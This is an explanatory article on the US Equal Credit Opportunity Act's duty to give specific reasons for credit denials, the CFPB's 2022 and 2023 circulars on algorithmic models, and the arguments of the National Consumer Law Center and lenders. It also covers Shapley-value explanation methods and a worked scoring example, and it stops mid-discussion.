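# The National Consumer Law Center and the Duty to Explain Algorithmic Credit Denials

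## What lenders must tell people they turn down, and what the two circulars said

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application for credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to get them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 federal law against credit discrimination, and from Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s binding rule on what the Act requires. Congress added the duty in 1976, long before lenders began to score applicants with machine-learning models they cannot always understand. In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars, policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer law, which said that lenders using such models have the same duty as other lenders. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025.

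The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a non-profit founded in 1969, works on consumer law for low-income people through advocacy, lawsuits and legal treatises, including *Credit Discrimination*. In October 2026, it and the Legal Defense Fund sued on behalf of two organisations to challenge recent amendments to Regulation B, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The amendments do not change the regulation's section on notices, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

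### The duty to give reasons

Section 1691(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives anyone against whom a lender takes "adverse action" the right to a statement of reasons. The statement meets the law "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

Under the CFPB's definitions in Regulation B, adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms, or refusing a customer's application for a higher limit. It does not include a change that affects all or substantially all accounts of a class, or action the lender takes because the customer is currently behind on payments. If someone asks for $20,000 and the lender offers $12,000, that counts as adverse action, and requires a notice, only if the applicant does not take the smaller loan. The duty to give notice applies to anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in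 the ordinary course of business, which can include an investor that influences a decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the deadlines and contents of these notices. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, within 30 days of acting against an existing account, and within 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. The written notice must describe the action, identify the lender and the federal agency responsible for its compliance, and state the ban on discrimination. It must also either give the reasons or disclose the right to ask for them. An applicant who receives only the disclosure has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally.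 Businesses with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

### Why Congress added it

The original Act of 1974 covered only sex and marital status and gave applicants no right to reasons. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, Congress extended the ban on discrimination to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and deliberately wrote the notice duty into the same section. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes the legislative history, in which the drafters called the requirement a "strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban because a lender that knows it must explain a refusal has less room to discriminate. The drafters also expected rejected applicants to learn where their credit standing fell short. Applicants learn nothing if they are told only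 that they don't meet a lender's standards, but they might if the lender cites their "short residence in the area" or recent change of job.

Requiring lenders to give a reason was also meant to let applicants correct any wrong or incomplete information behind a denial. An official at the federal Office of Consumer Affairs made a similar point to the White House while the bill awaited signature, in a memo now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). People already had a right to learn what information credit bureaus held on them, and the official argued that this right would be more useful once they knew what had counted against them.

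The same memo addressed the main objection in Congress, which was cost. Lenders already had to notify consumers whenever a credit report led to a refusal, so the official thought the cost of adding reasons would be negligible. The official assumed that lenders knew their reasons and only had to write them down. If a lender uses a model that nobody can readily follow, finding the reasons may cost more than writing them down.

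### What makes a reason specific

Regulation B adds to the statute by requiring the notice to indicate the "principal reason(s)", meaning the main factors that actually led to the decision. It also bars lenders from citing only their internal standards or policies, or saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Much of the practical detail is in the CFPB's official interpretations, its published commentary on the regulation. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored. It must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as the commentary's example of "age of automobile". If the lender combines a score with human review, the reasons must come from the stage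 the applicant failed. For example, if an applicant passes the automated score but a loan officer then refuses the application, the lender must give the officer's reasons.

Two further comments make the duty easier to meet. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

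This last concession gives applicants less information than the drafters had in mind in 1976, since their own example was *short* residence. The loss is small for a familiar factor like residence, because most people can guess that lenders prefer a settled address. It is harder to guess whether an older car helps or hurts when the stated reason is "age of automobile", and harder still to interpret some of the data that newer models use. The interpretations also give lenders some choice in how they pick reasons out of a score, which matters a good deal when the score comes from a complex model.

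Applicants often receive a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) on the same sheet of paper as the ECOA notice, and the two are easy to confuse. The FCRA notice covers the information behind a decision. A lender that relied on a credit report must disclose that fact, along with any credit score it used and generally up to four key factors that lowered the score. Employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports also have notice duties under the FCRA, whereas ECOA binds only creditors. The CFPB states in its commentary that listing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy ECOA. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused for another reason, such as income.

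### Circular 2022-03: no exception for opaque models

By the end of 2021 regulators had noticed that machine learning might make these rules harder to apply, though their tone was relaxed. Collazo, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, summarised a CFPB blog post in which the agency stressed that the regulation was flexible, since lenders need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness or keep to any particular list of reasons.

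The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, issued on 26 May 2022, was much firmer. It said that lenders must give specific reasons for a denial even when they rely on complex algorithms, so they may not use an algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

The CFPB's reasoning rests almost entirely on older text. The statute requires specific reasons, the regulation requires the principal ones, and the interpretations require them to match the factors actually considered. None makes an exception for any technology, so a lender whose model is too complicated or opaque to understand cannot use its "lack of understanding of its own methods" as a defence. The CFPB also relied on the 1976 purposes of the notice duty, citing two federal appeals court decisions, from 1983 and 2004, that had read the duty as a guard against discrimination and a way to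 educate consumers.

The notice provisions do not regulate models directly, but the duty to give reasons does seem to imply that a lender may not use a model whose refusals it cannot explain. If the duty has no exceptions, such a lender breaks the law every time it owes an applicant reasons, and it can comply only by making the model explainable or by no longer relying on it. A lender may still use a black-box model, one whose route from inputs to output is hard to follow, and comply with the circular if it can establish the true reasons for each refusal by some other means.

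The circular's first endnote addresses whether lenders can do so. Many lenders rely on post hoc explanation methods, which are applied to a finished model to estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. The CFPB observed that these methods only approximate the model. It wrote that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not explain what adequate validation involves or how close an approximation has to be, which is the circular's largest gap for a lender trying to comply.

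### Circular 2023-03: the checklist is no safe harbour

The second circular addresses how a lender can have accurate reasons for a denial and still send a useless notice. It starts from the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The best known, Form C-1, lists 23 reasons with a space beside each, from "No credit file" to "Bankruptcy", followed by a line marked "Other". Under the appendix, "proper use" of the form satisfies the duty to state reasons. A lender whose model draws on unusual data may well be tempted to tick the closest entry.

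In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, issued on 19 September 2023, the CFPB told enforcers that lenders may not rely on the checklist if the reasons on it fail to identify the principal reasons for a denial specifically and accurately. Lenders also generally may not give reasons so broad or vague that they obscure the real ones. If the form lacks the right entry, the lender must change the form or write the reason in under "Other".

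The appendix had already made the point about accuracy, warning that ticking the closest factor is not enough if the lender did not use it. In its example, a lender that considers references from banks but disregards those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Otherwise, an applicant with good references from finance companies would not know what was missing.

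The CFPB then applied the same reasoning to algorithms. In its main example, a lender using a complex model denies an applicant credit because of their chosen profession. The agency said that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, and neither would "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which is listed on Form C-1. It thought this would likely be true even if the lender regarded profession as a guide to future earnings.

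Suppose the applicant is a musician with a steady income. If the lender says the income is insufficient, the musician might ask for a smaller loan or send in more pay records, but neither may help, because the model counted the occupation itself. If the notice instead gave "type of occupation" as the reason, the musician could check that the lender had recorded the right job, try a lender that ignores occupation, or ask whether marking down that occupation hurts applicants of one sex or race more than others. Lenders wouldn't have to invent this wording, since it is among the sample reasons in Form C-3, the appendix's letter for lenders that use credit scoring.

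The other new example is a card issuer that cuts an existing customer's limit because of where they shop or what they buy. Giving the reason as "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" would likely be too vague. The CFPB expected the issuer to disclose details such as the type of establishment, its location or the type of goods. It had in mind a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had restricted credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

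This demand for detail is in some tension with the old rule that a lender need not explain how or why a factor mattered. The CFPB said in a footnote that applicants depend even more on a clear name for the factor because lenders can leave out that explanation. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open how specific the lender must be, and the agency hedged its new examples with "likely". It added that an honest notice does not make it lawful to use a factor, since a model that uses it may still discriminate.

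### Which of these texts bind a lender

The CFPB's circulars contain both restatements of binding law and the agency's own application of that law, and the later dispute depends on the difference between the two.

| Source | Legal force | What it adds on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Binding statute | A right to specific reasons |
| Regulation B, with Appendix C | Binding rule | Principal reasons; a failed score is not a reason; the closest entry on the form is not enough |
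| Official interpretations | The agency's formal reading, which protects lenders who follow it in good faith | Factors actually considered; more than four reasons unlikely to help; no need to say how or why |
| Circulars | Policy statements that bind no lender | No use of models that leave a lender unable to give reasons; validation of post hoc explanations; the profession and shopping examples |

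The Act gives the CFPB the power to write Regulation B, and a lender that breaks the regulation can face the Act's penalties. In 1976 Congress made lenders liable for an applicant's actual losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual suit.

The official interpretations rank below the regulation, but a lender that follows them in good faith is protected from civil liability. The 1976 amendments preserve this protection even if the agency later rescinds the interpretation or a court finds it invalid. The CFPB adds to the official interpretations only after publishing a proposal for comment. According to its *Appendix D to Part 1002*, the agency issues such interpretations outside the commentary only in unusual circumstances.

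Near the end of the 2023 circular, the CFPB described its circulars as general statements of policy that do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties" or create rights that anyone can enforce in court. It wrote them for the state attorneys general, bank regulators and other bodies that share enforcement, but lenders could also use them to learn how the CFPB expected those bodies to read the law.

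## NCLC's case for specific and useful reasons

NCLC made the first circular's main point in a joint letter in December 2020 and in its own comments in July 2021, well before the CFPB published the circular. Both times, NCLC also asked for protections that neither circular offered.

### The joint letter and NCLC's own comments

In 2020 the CFPB asked the public for views on ECOA and Regulation B. NCLC and 47 other consumer, civil rights and housing groups signed a reply, *Comments on the Request for Information on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2020). They argued that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit whether or not they use AI, and that a lender should not be able to hide behind a "black box" when someone questions its decision. They also wanted the CFPB to make sure that lenders regularly test their models, including those from vendors, for discrimination.

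The groups said that current notices in general, not only those involving AI, were not specific or clear enough for people to understand credit decisions. They asked the CFPB to insist on "more understandable and consumer-friendly reasons", to review the notices that lenders were sending, and to use focus groups and consumer tests to learn which kinds people find useful. They also wanted lenders to disclose the data behind loan terms as well as refusals, which goes further than ECOA requires.

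NCLC's own comments are a better guide to its position than a letter with 48 signatures, which shows what it was willing to support. The National Consumer Law Center (2021) sent the comments on 1 July 2021 to the CFPB and four other financial regulators, which were gathering views on financial firms' use of AI. The regulators had asked how lenders using AI could identify the reasons for a refusal, and whether Regulation B was clear enough about this. NCLC replied that the regulation needed no clarification. It did not say which methods lenders should use.

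Yet elsewhere in the comments NCLC called for more guidance and oversight on notices. The two positions are compatible if NCLC thought the rule was clear but doubted that lenders would follow it, and it did have doubts. At a CFPB "Tech Sprint" in October 2020, which an NCLC staff member helped judge, some teams tried to make algorithmic decisions easier to explain. NCLC was unsure whether their projects could find the "real, underlying reasons" for a model's decision, or whether the CFPB would hold lenders to that standard. The CFPB adopted that standard in 2022.

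### Why the applicant needs the true reason

NCLC argued that people who are refused credit need to know the specific reason in order to apply successfully later. If the stated reason is wrong, they may spend months fixing something that never counted against them. In *Comments of National Consumer Law Center on behalf of its low-income clients*, the NCLC attorney Williamson (2024) cited the 1983 appeals court case *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* The lender's notice blamed insufficient credit references, but the lender had actually objected to the applicant's short credit history and the size of the loan. Anyone who believed that notice would have looked for more references, when asking for a smaller loan might have worked.

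Knowing the true reason for a denial can also help an applicant find errors in the data. In 2014 NCLC published a report on the consumer information held by four data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. NCLC recalled in 2021 that the data was "riddled with errors", that the brokers had gathered most of it without people's knowledge, and that consumers had no easy way to dispute it. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (2021), a network of more than 600 community organisations, cited a Federal Trade Commission study that found errors on the ordinary credit reports of 21% of the consumers surveyed. Neither finding shows how often an error leads to a refusal, but an applicant who doesn't know which data the lender used has little chance of spotting one.

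NCLC's clearest example of a vague reason hiding the basis for a denial is about renting, which ECOA does not cover. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment complex. The complex turned him down after the screening company CoreLogic reported "disqualifying records" without saying what they were. The only record was a 2014 retail theft charge that had been withdrawn. The leasing agents couldn't see the charge, so they couldn't judge whether it mattered, and Arroyo couldn't argue that it didn't.

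Discrimination is harder to spot because applicants don't know how the lender treated anyone else. NCLC argued that notices can reveal a pattern. If a lender keeps giving the same reason to applicants of one race or sex, fair housing groups may investigate and perhaps bring a test case. A lender that knows this may also be more careful, which is the deterrent effect Congress intended in 1976.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because it depends on somebody gathering notices from many applicants and knowing their race or sex, and the notice rule doesn't require lenders to publish the notices or the demographic data. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition noted that mortgage lenders had to report demographic data, whereas compliance staff at other lenders often had to estimate it from customers' surnames and addresses. The 48 groups had themselves observed in *Comments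 on the Request for Information on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* that applicants usually see only their own offer or denial.

The lending example that NCLC discussed at greatest length came from testing by an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center. The group tested the online lender Upstart with hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. Upstart charged higher interest rates to those from community colleges and from historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions. Notices would probably not have revealed this, because a borrower who accepts a higher rate gets no statement of reasons under ECOA. NCLC wrote that discriminatory pricing was now the primary risk from AI for many consumers. It cited research by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who found that machine learning narrowed racial gaps in loan refusals but widened them in interest rates.

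NCLC therefore also asked regulators to make lenders test their models for disparate impact (the unjustified effect of a neutral policy on a protected group) and adopt less discriminatory alternatives. Even an honest notice can't replace such a test, because an accurate reason for denial, such as the lack of a credit file, may still reflect past discrimination. NCLC had made a similar point about credit scores in its report *Past Imperfect*, noting that Black, Latino and Asian consumers have lower scores as groups than white consumers.

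### Why opacity counts against a model

Lenders can give applicants the true reason for a denial only if they know it, and NCLC doubted that they always would. It wrote that the developers of a machine-learning model may not know how the model combines and weighs its variables, and may miss errors in the data. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition cited a 2021 survey in which 65% of 100 senior executives at AI-focused companies felt that their firms couldn't explain how their models worked. The companies were not necessarily lenders, so the survey is weak evidence about credit in particular.

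NCLC also complained that companies guard their models as trade secrets, which makes it difficult for researchers and advocates to check them for discrimination. A lender can give accurate reasons for a denial while keeping its model secret, so the notice duty does little to solve this problem. NCLC asked regulators to make firms tell the public as much as possible about how their models work.

NCLC's position on opaque models hardened slightly between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 it wrote that models that fail to provide specific and accurate reasons "must be reengineered", and in 2024 Williamson changed this to "reengineered or discarded". Read narrowly, NCLC was asking for no more than the 2022 circular requires. But in both years it also wrote that models must be "transparent and explainable to be effective". That could rule out an opaque model even if it came with a good post hoc explanation,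 but NCLC did not say whether it meant this.

The case for putting the burden on lenders is fairly strong. A lender chooses its model and can test or replace it, while an applicant can't see it. If opacity were an excuse, lenders would have less reason to find out how their models work. But putting the burden on lenders would hurt any applicants whom an opaque model would have approved and its replacement would turn down. NCLC accepted that automated underwriting may reduce denials among protected groups, but it did not estimate how many people would lose out if lenders had to discard some models.

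NCLC was also unsure how many lenders used such models. Williamson cited a 2023 survey by the mortgage company Fannie Mae in which 7% of mortgage executives said they had deployed AI or machine learning and 23% were trying it out. The most common use appeared to be time-consuming work such as reviewing documents. Given those figures, NCLC was warning mainly about future practices in mortgage lending.

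### How NCLC used the circulars

NCLC's earliest known statement about either circular dates from August 2024, though it may have responded sooner. Williamson quoted both with approval in that statement, a reply to a Treasury request for views on AI in financial services. The 2022 circular supported NCLC's existing argument. The 2023 circular helped explain why specific reasons matter more with complex models, because applicants may not expect a lender to use data from outside their application or credit file.

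Otherwise NCLC's argument about notices was largely the same as in 2021, in places word for word. It still rested on the statute, the regulation, the official interpretations and the legislative history, with the circulars as confirmation, so NCLC could make nearly the same case without the circulars. After the CFPB withdrew the guidance, NCLC's deputy director, Diane Thompson, said in the organization's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB's Withdrawal* that consumer lawyers could still look to it for its "persuasive value and legal reasoning". NCLC's online treatise library has entries for the CFPB's 2022 and 2023 circulars, but the entries only describe them.

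On the same day as Williamson's comments, NCLC joined 24 other groups in a letter to the Treasury (AFR Coalition, 2024). The groups complained that consumers could hardly find out what data a model used, whether the data was accurate or whether they could correct it. They called for independent tests before a model reaches the market, regular audits afterwards and an immediate stop to the use of any model that violates people's rights. The letter did not mention notices or the circulars. Its demands are much heavier than anything in the circulars, and they would apply even if every applicant received a perfect notice.

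NCLC's comments also went further than the circulars on what applicants should learn. In 2021 and 2024, it wrote that consumers are entitled to know what information lenders use to evaluate them and "how that information is being used". The official interpretations let a lender withhold part of this, because it need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The CFPB did not change that in the circulars, and NCLC, which had called the rule clear, did not ask for a change in either of its lists of recommendations.

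### When an accurate reason is not enough

The National Community Reinvestment Coalition objected to that concession. In its own reply to the five regulators in July 2021, it said the approach puts lenders' convenience ahead of applicants' needs, and it urged the CFPB to reconsider the content and form of notices. It thought the sample form's 23 reasons suited older scoring models based on linear regression, which add up each factor's separate effect, but could not explain models with hundreds or thousands of variables.

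The law firm Skadden similarly noted in *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) that the official commentary on choosing reasons from a credit score had not changed materially in more than 20 years. The CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help may be sound for a score with a dozen inputs, but Upstart said its model used more than 1,500 variables. If many of them each had a small effect on a decision, four reasons could all be true and still leave out most of what led to the refusal.

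| Issue | Regulation B and the circulars | NCLC | National Community Reinvestment Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that leave a lender unable to give reasons | Lenders may not use them | Lenders must re-engineer or discard them | They do not comply with Regulation B |
| How a factor counted | Lenders need not say | Consumers are entitled to know how lenders use their information | The CFPB should reconsider what notices contain |
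| Facts an applicant can't change | No general limit | No general limit requested | Lenders should need a substantial, legitimate reason to use them |
| Deadline for notices | Usually 30 days | No change requested | Shorter |

In the boldest of these requests, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition asked regulators to bar lenders from using data that applicants can't change, unless it served a "substantial, legitimate, and non-discriminatory interest". Its example of such a "locked box" model was one that refused an applicant mainly because of the average SAT (college entrance exam) score at their old college. The notice could be accurate, but the applicant could do nothing to improve their chances next time.

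This would be hard to apply. Nobody can undo a past bankruptcy, which is on the CFPB's list of sample reasons, and only time can lengthen a short credit history. Lenders would argue that both help predict repayment. If the exception covers them, the rule would change less than it appears to, and if it doesn't, lenders would lose some of their most familiar evidence.

A reason may also be useful when it concerns something applicants can't change. If a lender refuses someone because of their college's average SAT score, that person could apply to a lender that ignores it. A civil rights group could ask whether the factor puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, much as the Student Borrower Protection Center did with Upstart. Because NCLC wants to uncover discrimination, this could be one of the most valuable reasons for a notice to include. The decision to disclose a factor therefore shouldn't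 depend only on whether applicants can change it.

To correct a mistake, an applicant needs to know what information the lender had about them. "Length of residence" shows them where to look, but "length of residence: three months" would show someone who has lived at the same address for six years that the record is wrong. The CFPB did not ask for this detail in the circulars. NCLC wanted consumers to be able to check the information for inaccuracies, and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition wanted guidance on how to make that possible. The Coalition noted that one large online lender claimed to have more than 10,000 data points on every adult in the United States. Few people could check a file that large, so giving them the recorded value for each principal reason would probably be more practical.

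How much any of this would help is an empirical question, but in their arguments about notices, NCLC, the groups it joined, and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition cited no study of how people read or use them. The 48 groups came closest in 2020, when they asked the CFPB to run focus groups and consumer tests. One such test could give people notices based on a planted error, some showing the recorded value and some not, and count how many people spot the mistake and know how to challenge it.

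## The lenders' case, and whether complex models can give accurate reasons

Lenders, data companies and their lawyers mostly accept that applicants should get reasons. They want freedom in how they find and word those reasons, and they warn that strict rules could prevent some applicants from getting a loan. The dispute is partly technical, because a lender can comply only if it can work out why its model's output led to a denial.

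### The case for flexibility

The main argument for complex models is that they may approve more people with thin credit files, meaning little recorded borrowing. Knight (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*, cited research suggesting that these models help companies lend affordably to people whom traditional scores miss. FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests financial technology, told regulators in 2021 that the most widely used models could not score nearly 30% of African Americans and Hispanics, compared with about 16% of whites and Asians. If a new model can find good borrowers among them, a rule that keeps lenders from using it could leave those borrowers without credit.

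It is less clear that the model has to be opaque. FinRegLab's most striking figures came from the scoring company VantageScore, which reported gains in predictive performance of 16.6% for bank cards and 12.5% for car loans among people whose credit files had not changed in six months. But VantageScore had used machine learning to design scorecards, which are fairly easy to read. FinRegLab also cited a study that found scores for minority borrowers less reliable because their credit files contain little information, a problem that a more sophisticated model can't fix without better data. FinRegLab had more confidence in new kinds of data, such as records of bank account transactions, which a lender can also use in a simple model.

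The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA, 2020), which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, likewise called more varied data the key to financial inclusion. It quoted NCLC's Chi Chi Wu, who had told Congress in 2019 that such data "has the potential to benefit millions of consumers". NCLC therefore doesn't dispute the potential, but it thinks errors in such data make accurate reasons for denials more important. CDIA cited studies that found material errors in at most 2.2% of ordinary credit reports, but those studies didn't cover the newer data.

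Lenders can also quote the regulator, the CFPB, which wrote in a blog post of 7 July 2020, *Innovation spotlight*, that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the use of AI in lending, and that the rules had "built-in flexibility". The agency invited firms to test new kinds of notice under policies that offered some legal protection. It also acknowledged that the example methods for choosing reasons in the official interpretations dated from 1982 and might be hard to apply to AI, and it listed the accuracy of explanation methods among subjects it wanted to explore.

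After issuing the 2022 circular, the CFPB put a warning above the post, saying that it "conveys an incomplete description of the adverse action notice requirements" and repeating the circular's rule against models that a lender cannot explain. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the CFPB had offered flexibility in the original post for models "where the variables and key reasons are known" and never said there that a lender could use a model without knowing the reasons. The bigger change was in the circular's endnote, where the CFPB told lenders that they must be able to validate their explanation methods. Two years earlier, it had still wanted to explore how accurate such methods were.

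That endnote supports the lenders' best procedural complaint, that the CFPB changed what it expected of them without public comment. The agency had asked for views on AI and credit in 2020 and 2021, but it never published a draft of either circular. Some of the lenders' own lawyers thought little had changed. The law firm Ballard Spahr wrote in *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements*, published the same day as the 2022 circular, that the CFPB had shared no new information about the law and no guidance that would help lenders comply. NCLC had also said in 2021 that the regulation needed no clarification. Both were probably right about the basic duty, but the lenders have a point about validation, since the CFPB set no standard for it.

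Lenders also argue that more detail may confuse applicants. CDIA calculated that the CFPB's sample forms require a reading level above 12th grade, the last year of American high school. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives an example in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. A notice that named this combination would be more precise, but a reader might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans. NCLC and its allies agreed that notices were hard to understand, but they asked for plainer reasons and testing with consumers, not less detail.

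### Two ways to find the reasons

A lender can avoid some of the difficulty by using an inherently interpretable model, which people can follow directly. The traditional example is a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. Lenders can also put limits on a machine-learning model. A monotonicity constraint lets an input push the score in only one direction, so more missed payments can never help the applicant. A sparsity constraint limits how many inputs the model uses. FinRegLab found that firms often accepted such limits even when the limits made predictions less accurate.

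Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group, told the Treasury there was a strong argument for interpretable models wherever a lender must pinpoint the factors behind a decision that affects someone's rights. It was concerned that post hoc explanations have trouble with interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

Two common post hoc tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the applicant's, and takes the reasons from the simple model. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In lending, the "players" are facts about the applicant, and the result is the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score that the lender has to choose.

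### How the comparison changes the reasons

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 700 points. It subtracts 2 points for each percent of their credit limit they use, adds 1 for each month of credit history, and subtracts 10 for each recent credit application. It subtracts another 40 if they use more than 50% of their limit and have less than 36 months of history. Applicants need 740 points to be approved. An applicant who uses 60% of their limit, has 24 months of history and has made four recent applications scores 524, so the lender turns them down.

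The official interpretations describe two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

Suppose the average applicant uses 50% of their limit, has 84 months of history and has made two applications, for a score of 664. Most of the 140-point gap is easy to divide: 20 points come from higher use, 60 from shorter history and 20 from the extra applications. The other 40 are the penalty, which applies only because high use and short history occur together. The 1982 methods include no rule for dividing it, since they depend on each factor having its own score.

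Shapley values provide a rule for dividing the lost points among the factors. The lender starts with the average applicant's details, replaces them one at a time with the real applicant's, and notes how far the score falls at each step. If the lender replaces use first, the score falls by 20 points, because the average applicant's long history still prevents the penalty. Replacing history then lowers the score by 60 points plus the 40-point penalty, or 100. In the opposite order, history lowers it by 60, and use lowers it by 20 plus the penalty, or 60. The average over every possible order is 40 points for use and 80 for history. Applications account for 20 in any order.

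The table adds the same calculation for a typical person who just passed.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Points lost against the average | Typical person who just passed | Points lost against that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit used | 60% | 50% | 40 | 20% | 100 |
| Credit history | 24 months | 84 months | 80 | 96 months | 92 |
| Recent applications | 4 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
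| Score, or total gap | 524 | 664 | 140 | 746 | 222 |

The leading reason is short history if the lender compares the applicant with the average applicant, but high use if it compares them with someone who barely passed. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and the arithmetic is right each time. With only three factors, the lender could list them all, and the notice might look the same either way. But if a model has hundreds of inputs and the lender lists four, the choice of comparison can change which reasons appear on the notice.

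The comparison with people who just passed seems better suited to a refusal. In the example, the average applicant scores 664 and also fails, so a comparison with the average only explains why this applicant did worse than someone else the lender would refuse. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also favoured a reference close to the pass mark, because a notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. They examined a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to write notices. The procedure allows such a reference, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it using a much stronger reference applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

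The model in this example is completely transparent, since anyone can work out the score by hand. If lenders used transparent models, as NCLC demands, they wouldn't have to approximate, but they would still have to decide which comparison to use and how to divide a penalty that two factors share.

### Tests on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of explanation tools in lending, a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. The researchers applied tools from seven companies, and some open-source ones, to the same set of credit models. The models ranged in complexity from a logistic regression with just over forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

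The researchers didn't know the true reasons for each refusal, so they tested the tools indirectly. They improved the values of the inputs a tool had named and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell, then did the same with inputs chosen at random and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones. They also checked whether the model tended to refuse other applicants with similar credit characteristics.

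Some tools did well on these tests, even with complex models. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. A lender relying on a weak tool could unknowingly send notices with nearly arbitrary reasons. The gap between the best and worst tools was widest for the complex models.

Choosing a well-known method isn't enough to avoid this. Many tools based on SHAP did well but some did not, and FinRegLab suggested that differences in set-up and sampling could explain why. An exact Shapley calculation runs the model on every combination of the applicant's details and the reference's. That takes 8 runs for three factors but more than a million for twenty, so tools for large models usually need sampling or other shortcuts.

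The better tools agreed with one another more often, especially after the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Grouping can make a reason easier to understand but also makes it less specific. The researchers could not test how well lenders turn inputs into the reasons on a notice, because the credit bureau had masked some input descriptions. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and the tools are now several years old.

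Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated applicants to make up for the lack of known answers. They wrote a formula for the risk of default and generated 300,000 credit records in each of five runs. They trained a model on part of the data, set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20%, and calculated exact Shapley values for 400 refused applicants per run. To make the exact calculation feasible, they sorted the inputs into six groups, such as late payments and revolving credit (mainly credit cards). They compared each of these applicants with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed.

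The trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of refused applicants when both used the same 50 people. Models built with two other software packages agreed with the first model on the leading reason for 94% to 97%. This is encouraging because *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of a credit card default model, treats it as vital for notices that explanations stay stable when a model changes slightly. Still, a lender that turned down 100,000 people could give several thousand of them a different leading reason by switching software.

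The choice of comparison group mattered much more. Sudjianto and Burakov first compared each applicant with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with the ones who most resembled the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants.

In their most detailed example, an applicant had recently been at least 90 days late on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random sample also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% had any late account, so late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had been late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit was the leading reason. The first reason might lead the applicant to check the record of late payments, and the second to pay down a card. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large.

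Everyone in both comparison groups had narrowly passed, so the 32% figure suggests that a lender that decides to compare applicants with people who narrowly passed still has an important choice to make. It doesn't measure the difference between the two methods in the official interpretations. The exact figure could be quite different for real lenders, whose models may have many more inputs and fit the data less well.

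### Whether there is one true set of reasons

A lender that has chosen a comparison must still decide what makes a reason a principal one. In the worked example, Shapley values attribute 40 points of the gap with the average applicant to high credit use. But if the record was wrong and the applicant really used 50% of their limit, correcting it would add 60 points, because the whole penalty would disappear.

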